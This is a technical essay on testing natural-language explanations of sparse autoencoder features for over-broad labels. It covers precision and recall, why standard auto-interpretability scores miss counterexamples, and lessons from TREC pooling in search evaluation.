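# Testing feature explanations for false positives with adversarial counterexamples

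## What a feature explanation claims and how it can be wrong

A feature explanation is a short statement in ordinary language about which texts activate one internal component of a language model, such as "mentions of days of the week." Researchers collect millions of these explanations to find out what a model has learned and what it is computing on a given input, and language models now write most of them. An explanation can be wrong by leaving out texts that activate the component or by including texts that do not. Testers can find omissions by reading enough of the activating texts. Texts wrongly included are false positives, and testers have to search for them elsewhere because they never appear among the activating texts. Each one is a counterexample to the explanation, and a deliberate search for them is adversarial.

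### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it holds a long list of numbers for each token, the activation vector. The entries of that list are the neurons. They would be the natural things to name if each stood for one thing, but many do not. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small model that activated on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their way out was to look at directions in the space of activations, that is, at weighted combinations of many neurons. They call such a direction a feature and approximate the activation vector $x$ of a token by a sum over features,

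$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b$ is a constant vector, and the number $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation on that token.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns these directions from data. Its encoder computes the feature activations from the activation vector, and its decoder tries to rebuild the vector from them using the sum above. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises total activation, which pushes most features to exactly zero on any one token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and found fewer than 300 features active on an average token. One of these features activates on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*,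 Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, using a variant that keeps only the few largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. In both kinds of SAE, an inactive feature has an activation of exactly zero, so it is easy to check a prediction that a feature will be active.

### How explanations come about

An SAE produces directions and activations but doesn't describe its features in words. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a typical way to generate these descriptions in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run 10 million tokens of web text through the model and record where each feature activates. For each feature, they pick 40 activating excerpts of 32 tokens, mark the activating tokens, and ask a second language model, the explainer, for a concise description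 of what the excerpts have in common. Their instructions to the explainer include an example in which the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the description is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". They estimate the cost at about $200 for a million features.

The method has changed little since. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses ten documents from different activation levels, including some where the feature is inactive, and limits the description to 20 words.

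Forty activating excerpts show which properties the texts share, but not which of those properties are necessary to activate the feature. If every excerpt mentions a weekday, and only ever in a timetable, "days of the week" and "days of the week in timetables" fit equally well, so the excerpts can't rule out the broader explanation.

The choice of excerpts also affects how broad an explanation is. Paulo and colleagues found that the most strongly activating excerpts lead to narrow explanations, while excerpts from the whole range of activation can lead to very broad ones. For one feature, the strongest excerpts led to an explanation about buffers, things that separate or protect, while a wider sample added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. For another, the strongest excerpts led to an explanation about food, often leftovers, while the wider sample produced a vague sentence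 about tokens near prepositions, articles and words of possession or quantity, which would fit most English prose. Using that vague sentence, a language model distinguished active from inactive contexts with 54% accuracy, barely above chance, compared with 89% using the food explanation.

### The explanation as a classifier

People use a feature's explanation to predict what the feature will do on texts nobody has looked at, even though the explanation may read like a summary of some examples. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a feature description as a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI had already made this testable by treating the explanation as a classifier that labels every context (a stretch of text) "active" or "inactive".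 Paulo and colleagues defend using only two classes on the grounds that a feature is active on less than 0.01% of contexts, so knowing whether it activates captures most of the variation, and the exact strength adds comparatively little.

Testing the prediction requires choosing how strongly a feature must activate to count as active. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active at all. The share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% above an activation of 5. Raising the threshold therefore removes activations that the explanation misses. It cannot remove counterexamples and may add some, because a token that fits the explanation but activates the feature only weakly now counts as inactive.

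Context length also matters. Dugan and colleagues use a feature's highest activation anywhere in a document as its value for the whole document. A long document can therefore activate the feature at a token unrelated to the explanation and still count as evidence for the explanation.

With both choices made, every context falls into one cell of this table.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
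|---|---|---|
| **Explanation covers the context** | true positive | false positive: a counterexample |
| **Explanation does not cover the context** | false negative: a missed activation | true negative |

Writing TP, FP and FN for the number of true positives, false positives and false negatives, the two measures of quality are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}.$$

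Precision is the share of covered contexts that activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating contexts that the explanation covers. Neither formula includes true negatives, which would otherwise dominate the scores because almost every context is one.

Both numbers depend on the collection of texts used to measure them. Dugan and colleagues imagine a feature that activates on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears only after "Hello" in the collection, the explanation "the word Tom" has 100% precision there but is still wrong about the feature. A single "Tom" after "Goodbye" would refute the explanation as a universal claim, but would barely change the precision in a large collection. Searching for counterexamples and estimating precision are therefore separate tasks, though one can inform the other.

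The explanations discussed so far describe what activates a feature. Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. For example, Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of input. Testing an explanation of a feature's effect on output requires intervening on the model, not just checking which texts activate the feature.

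### The word "stop"

Gao and colleagues describe a feature from earlier work at OpenAI that was active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation "stop" still scored well, although it omits the preceding word. EleutherAI adapted this into an example in which a feature activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it covers "stop" in any context, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses "stop" after "won't".

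To illustrate the difference with invented counts, suppose that 1,000 of one million contexts contain "stop": 60 after "don't", 40 after "won't", 50 after another negative contraction such as "didn't", and 850 elsewhere. The feature is active only on the 100 contexts where "stop" follows "don't" or "won't".

| Explanation | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 100 | 900 | 0 | 10% | 100% |
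| "Stop" after a negative contraction | 100 | 50 | 0 | 67% | 100% |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 60% |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

A broad explanation can easily have high recall. "Any text at all" would also have a recall of 100% here, but a precision of 0.01%. The explanation in the second row is more misleading because it sounds like a finding about grammar, and a reader who tried it on a few sentences with "stop" would probably see nothing wrong. Refuting it requires "didn't stop" or something close. "Please don't go" is a hard negative, since it resembles the activating texts but leaves the feature inactive. However, only "any text at all" covers it, so it doesn't count against any of the other explanations.

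An explanation can also fail on both measures. Gao and colleagues computed precision and recall for explanations in the form of word patterns, which a program can match against text with little computation. One of their examples has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

Over-broad explanations of real features are easy to find. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, labelled one feature "English negative contractions using 'n't'". *SAGE* (2025), which presents a program that tests explanations as it writes them, reports that this feature did not activate on "won't" or "don't". *SAEExplainer* (2026) examines a feature that Neuronpedia described as web development instructions. Texts written to match that description did not activate the feature, but texts written to match a narrower explanation, about the programming language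 Dart, did. Both papers chose these cases to promote a competing explainer, so the cases show that explanations can be far too broad, but not how often this happens.

Dugan and colleagues come closer to measuring how often descriptions are too broad. They had language models translate a subset of their descriptions into regular expressions, which are search patterns that a program can apply exactly, and compared the matches with the features' activations. The expressions fit almost perfectly for roughly half the features and were too broad, to varying degrees, for the other half. The check was informal, and a poor translation would make a good description look worse. Even so, the result is in some tension with the paper's conclusion that the descriptions have high precision.

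### The same words with other meanings

Most papers measure how well a feature detects a concept. Testing an explanation instead treats the feature's activations as the truth and checks the explanation against them. The same terms refer to different quantities in the two approaches.

Bricken and colleagues call a feature specific if the concept is usually present when the feature is on, and sensitive if the feature is usually on when the concept is present. If the explanation names the concept, the feature's specificity is the explanation's recall, and the feature's sensitivity is the explanation's precision. The 81% for Arabic script is therefore a recall. Paulo and colleagues apply the same two terms to the explanation, apparently in their standard statistical sense, where sensitivity is recall and specificity is the share of inactive contexts that the explanation doesn't cover. An explanation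 can have high specificity and still have low precision. With the invented counts, for example, "the word 'stop'" has a specificity of 99.9% and a precision of 10%.

"False positive" can also refer to the opposite error. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines features that other researchers had linked to reasoning. It defines false positives as texts without reasoning that activate the feature, and false negatives as passages of reasoning that don't activate it.

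| Term | Where | Meaning for the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity of a feature | Bricken and colleagues; Templeton and colleagues | Recall |
| Sensitivity of a feature | Bricken and colleagues | Precision |
| Sensitivity of an explanation | Paulo and colleagues | Recall |
| Specificity of an explanation | Paulo and colleagues | Share of inactive contexts left uncovered |
| False positive of a feature | Ma and colleagues | Missed activation (false negative) |
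| False negative of a feature | Ma and colleagues | Counterexample (false positive) |

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) uses "sensitivity" in another sense, to mean how reliably a feature activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. This measure does not involve an explanation, so it describes the feature and is not the precision of any label. Tian, Tian and Hu chose it because low precision can mean either that the description is inaccurate or that the feature has gaps. The Arabic feature has such gaps. It does not activate on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different Arabic feature activates instead. When testing explanations, these still count as errors in "Arabic script", even though one might blame the feature, because that explanation predicts activation there.

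The vocabulary is imbalanced, and so is what people have measured. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate how well about 1,000 activating texts per feature fit the proposed concept, which bears on recall. They found sensitivity harder to quantify because it is difficult to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way. They did a spot check instead, and found that the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge activated the bridge feature strongly in several languages. They also warned that many features may represent something more specific than their examples reveal.

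For anyone who relies on a label, one that is too broad is more harmful than one that is too narrow. Bricken and colleagues name monitoring a network for a specific feature as one use of their method. Suppose an operator monitors a feature labeled "harmful requests" that activates only on requests about weapons. Every other harmful request is a counterexample to the label. These requests trigger no alarm, so the operator assumes that nothing harmful came in.

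## Why the usual scores miss false positives

Researchers who generate millions of explanations also score them automatically. A language model reads an explanation and some contexts and predicts where the feature is active, and the score measures how well its predictions match the real activations. The score depends heavily on which contexts the testers choose. In the standard scoring sets, at least half of the contexts activate the feature and most of the rest are random samples from a large body of text, so the sets seldom include the contexts that an overly broad explanation wrongly covers.

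### How the scores work

The oldest method is simulation. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues applied it to individual neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the steps. GPT-4 reads the 20 texts, out of 50,000, that activate a neuron most strongly and writes an explanation. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, receives only the explanation and a text, and predicts the neuron's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the predictions are useless.

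Neurons activate so rarely that a small random sample of texts may contain almost no activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored explanations on a top-and-random sample of five of the most strongly activating texts and five random ones. Scores were higher on these samples. Paulo and colleagues write that this practice reduces noise with little compute but introduces bias, and that it also became the standard for SAE features.

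Detection is an easier task. A language model, the scorer, reads five short contexts at a time and judges whether each one fits the explanation, without having to say which token activates the feature. EleutherAI tested each explanation on 50 activating contexts, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random inactive ones. Because these groups differed in size, it reported balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of inactive contexts that the scorer rejects. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 contexts of each kind.

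In fuzzing, the scorer sees excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marking fits the explanation. EleutherAI used 70 excerpts per feature, all of which activated it. Of these, 50 had their active tokens marked, and the other 20 had randomly chosen inactive tokens marked. For the feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", a correct marking highlights "stop" and an incorrect one highlights some other word nearby. A scorer with the over-broad explanation "the word 'stop'" can get nearly every item right, because hardly any excerpt has "stop" in the wrong setting. The number of marked tokens can also reveal whether a marking is correct. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a rule that only counts marked tokens is right on almost every item once it is given the number of tokens that incorrect markings cover.

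The method that needs the least compute treats the explanation as a search query. It uses a small embedding model to turn the explanation and the contexts into vectors, then ranks the contexts by how close their vectors are to the explanation's. The embedding score is the probability that a random active context ranks above a random inactive one (AUC). Paulo and colleagues also tried surprisal, which measures how much an explanation helps a language model predict the text of a context.

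*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that simulation and detection remain the two dominant approaches. Some current work uses no inactive contexts, so its scores can't detect false positives. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), for example, GPT-4o reads a feature's top-activating contexts and returns both a description and an interpretability score.

### What random negatives reveal

Suppose a feature is active on 1 context in 10,000, and its explanation covers 1 context in 100, including all the active ones. In a million contexts, the feature is active on 100 and the explanation covers 10,000, so 9,900 of those are counterexamples. Recall is 1 and precision is 0.01. But balanced accuracy is about 0.995, because the explanation leaves 99% of the inactive contexts uncovered.

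A tester who draws 20 random inactive contexts has a 0.99% chance of hitting a counterexample with each draw. The chance of finding none is

$$\left(1 - \frac{9{,}900}{999{,}900}\right)^{20} \approx 0.82 .$$

The table repeats the calculation for narrower and broader explanations of the same feature, all with a recall of 1. The second row matches the invented counts for "the word 'stop'" in the previous section.

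| Share of contexts covered | Precision | Balanced accuracy | Chance that 20 random negatives include no counterexample | Same, with 100 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9995 | 98% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 82% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.001 | 0.95 | 12% | below 0.1% |

Precision falls a thousandfold from the first row to the last, while balanced accuracy falls by 0.05. The reason is the base rate, the share $\pi$ of all contexts on which the feature is active. If $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the share of inactive contexts that the explanation covers, then

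$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)} .$$

With $r = 1$ and $f = 0.0099$, precision is 0.01 at the natural base rate of 1 in 10,000. In a scoring set with equal numbers of active and inactive contexts, $\pi$ is one half and precision is 0.99. Computing precision on the scoring set therefore doesn't help unless the tester corrects for the artificial base rate. Even the corrected estimate is nearly useless with 20 negatives, because it is 1 if none of them is a counterexample and 0.002 if one is.

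These figures also assume that the scorer makes no mistakes. A scorer that wrongly marks 5% of inactive contexts as matching the explanation would produce about five false alarms in 100 negatives, and a single real counterexample would be hard to notice among them.

Random negatives do expose extremely broad explanations. *SAEExplainer* reports a feature that activates on the word "Hates" in film titles, which a competing method had explained as third-person singular verbs. Most paragraphs of English contain such a verb, so a few random contexts would refute that explanation. The explanation "the word 'stop'" is much harder to refute this way. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that random inactive contexts can't show whether a feature activates on a token everywhere or only in a certain setting, because the token is unlikely to occur in them.

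Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, had made the same argument about simulation. They imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". The five top-activating texts all contain "2000", so the simulator gets them right. It will make a mistake only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If a share $n$ of the texts in the corpus contain it, the chance of that is

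$$1 - (1-n)^5 \approx 5n .$$

If "2001" occurs in one text in a thousand, the explanation has a 99.5% chance of avoiding any such mistake and can get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues put its precision at 0.50 because their test would sample the two years equally. In a real corpus, its precision would depend on how often each year appears, but the simulation score would be just as uninformative.

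### An audit of high-scoring explanations

Huang and colleagues then measured the accuracy of the high-scoring explanations that Bills and colleagues had produced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. In its summary of that paper, OpenAI reported explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Most scored poorly, but more than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the explanation accounted for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 such neurons and drew 300 at random.

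They built two sets of sentences for each explanation. To measure precision, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and a sentence containing each one. They counted the explanation's prediction as correct if the neuron's activation was above zero on any token of the word or phrase. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for token sequences that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered them. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

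Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. The explanations therefore carried information, but on average more than a third of the examples they covered did not activate the neuron. A neuron explained as "color-related words" activated on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". Another, explained as names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, activated on Einstein but not on Stephen Hawking. Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, against 0.62 for the rest.

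One neuron had the explanation "days of the week". The counterexamples were days without "on" before them. The explanation also missed activations on other words after "on", including "Google" and "Facebook". Both errors occur because the explanation names the most frequent kind of word after "on" but leaves out "on" itself.

All 300 explanations had original simulation scores between 0.8 and 1. Within that range, the correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1, so a higher score did not indicate a more accurate explanation. The correlation could be stronger across the full range of scores, because such a narrow range weakens any correlation.

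The audit dates from an earlier stage of the field and tested neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. Huang and colleagues found that most of the missed activations formed coherent concepts of their own. SAEs are meant to separate such concepts into different features, so the recall of 0.50 may not apply to SAE features. The precision figure weights every listed phrase equally, however rare it is in ordinary text, so it doesn't estimate precision on a corpus.

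Later work also found over-broad explanations of SAE features. EleutherAI had a model write ten texts to match each of 300 explanations, and for a significant fraction of the explanations, the texts did not activate the feature. In October 2026, Dugan and colleagues still listed high recall and low precision as a limitation of both their own descriptions and the current literature, although their informal check found this problem in only about half of the descriptions they tested.

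### Patterns that a program can check

OpenAI's 2023 work credits Leo Gao with discovering the "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that explanations were too broad. A year later, Gao and colleagues wrote that explanations that look convincing can have good recall but poor precision, and that the simulation score depends disproportionately on recall. They expected the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become rarer and more specific. The formula above supports this, since for a fixed $f$, precision falls almost in proportion to the base rate once the feature is rare.

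Gao and colleagues considered it too expensive to measure precision by simulation, because GPT-4 would have had to read an enormous amount of text. They replaced the English explanations with token patterns, using an improved version of a method called Neuron to Graph. For each activating text, the program finds the shortest run of tokens, ending at the active one, that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces each token in that run with a blank, one at a time. If the feature stays active, that position becomes a wildcard that any token can fill. The program also inserts a blank at the start to test whether the feature depends on the position in the text. It builds the explanation from up to 16 randomly chosen activations and measures recall on another 16.

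Precision is then easy to measure, because a program can find where the pattern matches and look up whether the feature is active there. No judge has to decide whether the explanation covers a context.

Gao and colleagues used the patterns to compare two kinds of SAE. The patterns' recall was more than 1.5 times as high for the kind that keeps only the largest activations on each token as for the older kind, but their precision was slightly lower. Raising the activation threshold would have a similar effect, because it removes missed activations but no counterexamples.

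Token patterns can express "'stop' after 'don't'" but not "sarcastic praise", and Gao and colleagues say that these patterns capture only very simple regularities. A feature that is active on most tokens also gets high precision trivially, because almost any pattern will match active tokens. Gao and colleagues hoped for richer explanations that could still be checked without much compute, and for ways to approximate the precision of explanations in ordinary English.

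### Testing the metrics themselves

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines which metrics can detect an over-broad explanation. It describes every evaluation as a comparison of two lists with one entry per input. One list holds the activations of the neuron or feature, and the other records whether the explanation applies. The paper uses this framework to compare 18 metrics from 19 earlier studies and from general statistics.

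Oikarinen and colleagues then damaged correct explanations in two ways. The Missing Labels Test removes a random half of the inputs to which the explanation applies, which makes it too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds random inputs until the explanation applies to twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound metric's score should fall in both tests. A metric passed a test if its score fell by at least 0.001 on more than 90% of units. They applied this criterion both to real units from vision and language models and to simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. The table gives the results for real units.

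| Metric | Fell when the explanation became too narrow | Fell when it became too broad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | fail |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | fail |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% | fail |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99% | 100% | pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | pass |
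| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | pass |

Cosine similarity and intersection over union also passed. Intersection over union is the number of true positives divided by the number of contexts where the neuron is active, the explanation applies, or both. Unlike recall, precision fails because it ignores false negatives. If a neuron activates on all pets, the explanation "dogs" has perfect precision, so searching only for counterexamples would favour explanations that are too narrow.

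Most of the failures come from rare activation. For a simulated unit that is active on a share $\gamma$ of inputs, doubling the coverage of a perfect explanation lowers balanced accuracy by

$$\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)} .$$

The loss is 0.056 if the unit is active on 1 in 10 inputs, but only 0.00005 if it is active on 1 in 10,000. F1 falls by a third in both cases. Every metric except recall detects the extra coverage when units are active on more than 10% of inputs, but SAE features are active far less often.

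The two correlation rows matter most for simulation. Both use the same metric, but it passes on a uniform sample of inputs and fails on a sample of 25 top-activating and 25 random inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same difference in a second experiment, which tested whether each metric ranks the correct explanation of a unit above incorrect ones. Correlation scored 0.88 out of 1 on uniform samples and 0.66 on top-and-random samples. Most of these units came from the final layer of a model, where the correct explanation is known, and hidden features may behave differently.

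A better metric is therefore not enough. For the explanation that covers 1 context in 100, F1 is 0.02 at the natural base rate, but F1 would be 0.995 on a scoring set of 100 active and 100 random inactive contexts, one of them a counterexample. Oikarinen and colleagues note that testers can oversample active inputs without failing the Extra Labels Test if they correct for the sampling.

Random extra labels may seem an unrealistic model of a broad explanation, since people overgeneralise from dogs to animals, not to arbitrary objects. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test on an image classifier with real wider categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and call the results essentially identical. The verdicts on the metrics in the table did hold, but some of the numbers changed considerably. Balanced accuracy fell on 65% of units with the real categories and on none with the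 random labels. The results also depend on the cut-off of 0.001. In one setting, balanced accuracy fell by at least 0.001 on only 23% of units, but by at least 0.0001 on almost all of them. The metric does respond to extra coverage, but the change is smaller than the noise in a scoring set of a few dozen contexts.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) identifies a related weakness in detection. Its corpus contains more than 100 features with the explanation "plural nouns", and each can score well because the scorer is never asked to distinguish between features. If two of these features activate on different plural nouns, the explanation cannot have perfect precision and recall for both.

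### The case for cheap scores

Testers use these scores because they have millions of explanations to evaluate. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of using the language model Llama 3.1 70B to score 100,000 features on 100 contexts each. They also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations described particular contexts, 700 in total, and computed the rank correlation between these ratings and each score.

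| Score | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |

The lower price for simulation requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their best models. Fuzzing is both cheaper than simulation and closer to human judgement. The scores also separate generated explanations from random ones, with median fuzzing scores of 0.76 for generated explanations and 0.51, about chance, for random ones. That is enough to discard hopeless explanations or to compare two ways of writing explanations.

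Agreement with human ratings is weaker evidence on false positives. The highest rating was for an explanation that "describes the activation of the tokens", which makes sense only for a context where the feature is active. People who rate such contexts judge whether the explanation covers them, so their ratings measure recall. A person who saw only "don't stop" and "won't stop" would have no reason to mark down the explanation "the word 'stop'".

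Paulo and colleagues recommend using several scores together because the scores fail in different ways. One explanation described verbs that connect a subject with further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, where the scorer wrongly accepted ordinary sentences with linking verbs. The gap between the scores showed that the explanation was too broad, but only because linking verbs are common enough to appear in random text.

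Recent findings cast doubt on the scores even for comparing SAEs. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* cites two findings from 2026 that the settings of the scoring pipeline affect scores more than the SAE's design does, and that SAEs trained on random models score close to those trained on real ones. Paulo and colleagues had found a clear gap when the SAE itself, rather than the model, was random, with a median fuzzing score of 0.55 for the random SAE.

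Using more random negatives would eventually reveal the counterexamples, but it is expensive. A tester needs about 3,300 random negatives for a 95% chance of finding even one counterexample to an explanation that covers 1 context in 1,000. At Paulo and colleagues' cost per context for detection, that comes to roughly $190,000 for a million features, compared with $5,900 for the usual 100 contexts. Human judgement costs even more. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the budget is about $2.20 for each pair of neuron and explanation, with three raters and 180 inputs, and the expected error in the resulting correlation is 20 to 25%. Testers can spend the same money on hard negatives instead, but they then have to decide what to assume about the texts that nobody judged.

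## What search-engine evaluation teaches about texts nobody judged

People who evaluate search engines have had to decide for decades how to treat documents nobody has judged. They compare systems on collections of hundreds of thousands or millions of documents, too many to read for every query. They judge a small, deliberately chosen part of the collection, treat the rest as irrelevant, and measure how much this assumption distorts the results. Much of what they have learned applies to feature explanations, because an explanation works like a query, and a counterexample is like a relevant document that a search engine fails to return.

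### Test collections and pooling

A test collection consists of documents, queries and relevance judgments, which record whether a document answers a query. A program can then score any search system by comparing the documents the system returns with the judgments. The first collections were small enough for people to judge every document for every query. *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (Otero, Parapar and Ferro, 2023) explains that in a large collection, judging a random sample is no substitute for judging everything, because so few documents are relevant to any one query that the sample would contain almost none. Random negatives fail to expose over-broad explanations for the same reason.

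TREC, a series of evaluation workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1992, uses pooling instead. Research groups run their systems on the same documents and queries and submit ranked lists of results, called runs. For each query, the organisers merge the top $k$ documents from many runs into one pool, where $k$ is the pool depth, and an assessor judges everything in it. Documents outside the pool stay unjudged and count as irrelevant. Pooling relies on good systems putting relevant documents near the top, so that many different systems together find most of them.

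*Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) describes one of the most thorough examples, the TREC-8 collection of 1999. It has about 525,000 documents and 50 queries, and its pools contain the top 100 documents from each of 71 runs. Because the runs overlapped, assessors had to make only 86,830 judgments. They judged about 1,700 documents per query, which is still just 0.3% of the collection.

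An invented example shows what can go wrong. Systems A and B both search for the exact words "car safety", and each contributes its top five documents to the pool. The pool contains seven different documents, three of them relevant. A finds all three and B finds two. A year later, somebody tests system C, which also recognises synonyms. C returns one of the relevant documents from the pool and four unjudged documents about automobiles, three of which are relevant. The whole collection contains six relevant documents.

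| System | Precision, judged by the pool | True precision | Recall, judged by the pool | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 100% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 67% | 33% |
| C | 20% | 80% | 33% | 67% |

Here precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the system returns. When the systems are scored using only the pool, the best one ranks last and the other two appear to have twice their true recall. Judging C's four new documents would correct every number in the table.

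### How much pooling distorts the results

Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, examined early TREC collections and concluded that they allowed reliable comparisons between systems but overestimated recall, because the pools had probably missed many relevant documents. To estimate the effect on systems that did not contribute to the pool, Zobel took each run that did, removed the relevant documents that only that run had contributed, and scored it again. The average change in score indicates how much the collection underrates systems outside the pool.

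*Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) reports that Zobel's test changed scores by an average of 0.5% for TREC-5 and 2.2% for TREC-3. A stricter version leaves out all runs from the same research group, since these are often nearly identical. It changed scores by 0.8% for TREC-8, but by 6.3% and 8.0% for two collections that tested search across languages. Replacing the assessors can change scores by one or two percent, so TREC regarded changes of that size as noise.

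Then, in 2005, one run failed the test badly. TREC had built a collection from about a million news articles, pooling the top 55 documents from 50 runs. The system behind this run built its queries from documents already judged relevant in an older collection, while other systems relied mainly on the words in the query's title. The run added 2,750 documents to the pools, including 405 relevant ones that none of the other 49 runs had contributed. Without those 405 documents, its score would have fallen by 23%.

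Buckley and colleagues traced the problem to the size of the collection. A sensible system ranks documents containing the title words first. A larger collection has more such documents, and they can fill the whole pool when its depth is fixed. On the same 50 queries, an average title word appeared in 72% of the known relevant documents, compared with 59% in the older collection, which was half the size. The missing documents disproportionately expressed the idea in other words.

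The leave-out test detected this bias only because one run didn't share it. The web collection that TREC built in the same year had 25 million pages, and a title word appeared, on average, in 90% of its known relevant documents. Yet the average change in the test was only 3.9%, because nearly all the systems relied on title words and leaving out one system made little difference. A small change can mean either that the pool is nearly complete or that all its sources miss the same documents.

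Neural search systems, which compare meanings as well as words, provided a new test of pools built from older systems. In *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020) ranked neural systems using pools of depth 10 built only from traditional systems. They compared each ranking with the one from the full set of judgments, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. $\tau$ was 0.68 for documents and 0.57 for short passages when the measure used the top ten results, but about zero when it used only the first relevant result. Pools from neural systems ranked other neural systems much better.

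Voorhees and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about TREC-8. They ran three neural systems and two newer traditional ones on the collection, added 52 old runs that had not contributed to the pools, and had assessors judge the 3,842 new documents in the top 50. Only 158 were relevant, and the ranking of systems hardly changed, with $\tau$ above 0.99. They attribute their disagreement with Yilmaz and colleagues to the quality of the pools. TREC-8's pools were deep and included manual runs, in which people had searched by hand. These runs alone supplied 1,131 of the 4,728 relevant documents.

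Voorhees and colleagues then removed those 1,131 documents and let the new runs and the old unused ones fill the gap. The replacements recovered fewer than 100. The ranking of systems still barely changed ($\tau$ was 0.98), although about a fifth of the known relevant documents were missing. That stability is enough for ranking search engines, but it is much less useful for testing feature explanations, because the missing documents are the counterexamples that could show an explanation is too broad.

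When judgments are cheap, testers can judge every new document. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) compared 11 search systems on four benchmarks, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. They left out one family of systems at a time and treated the documents only that family had retrieved as irrelevant. This reversed the order of 8 pairs of systems on one benchmark, 10 on another, 1 on a third and none on the fourth. Judging the new documents removed all 19 reversals, which was almost guaranteed because the complete pool determined which order counted as correct. The more useful finding is that 766,350 judgments cost about $800 in a practical application with 62 search configurations.

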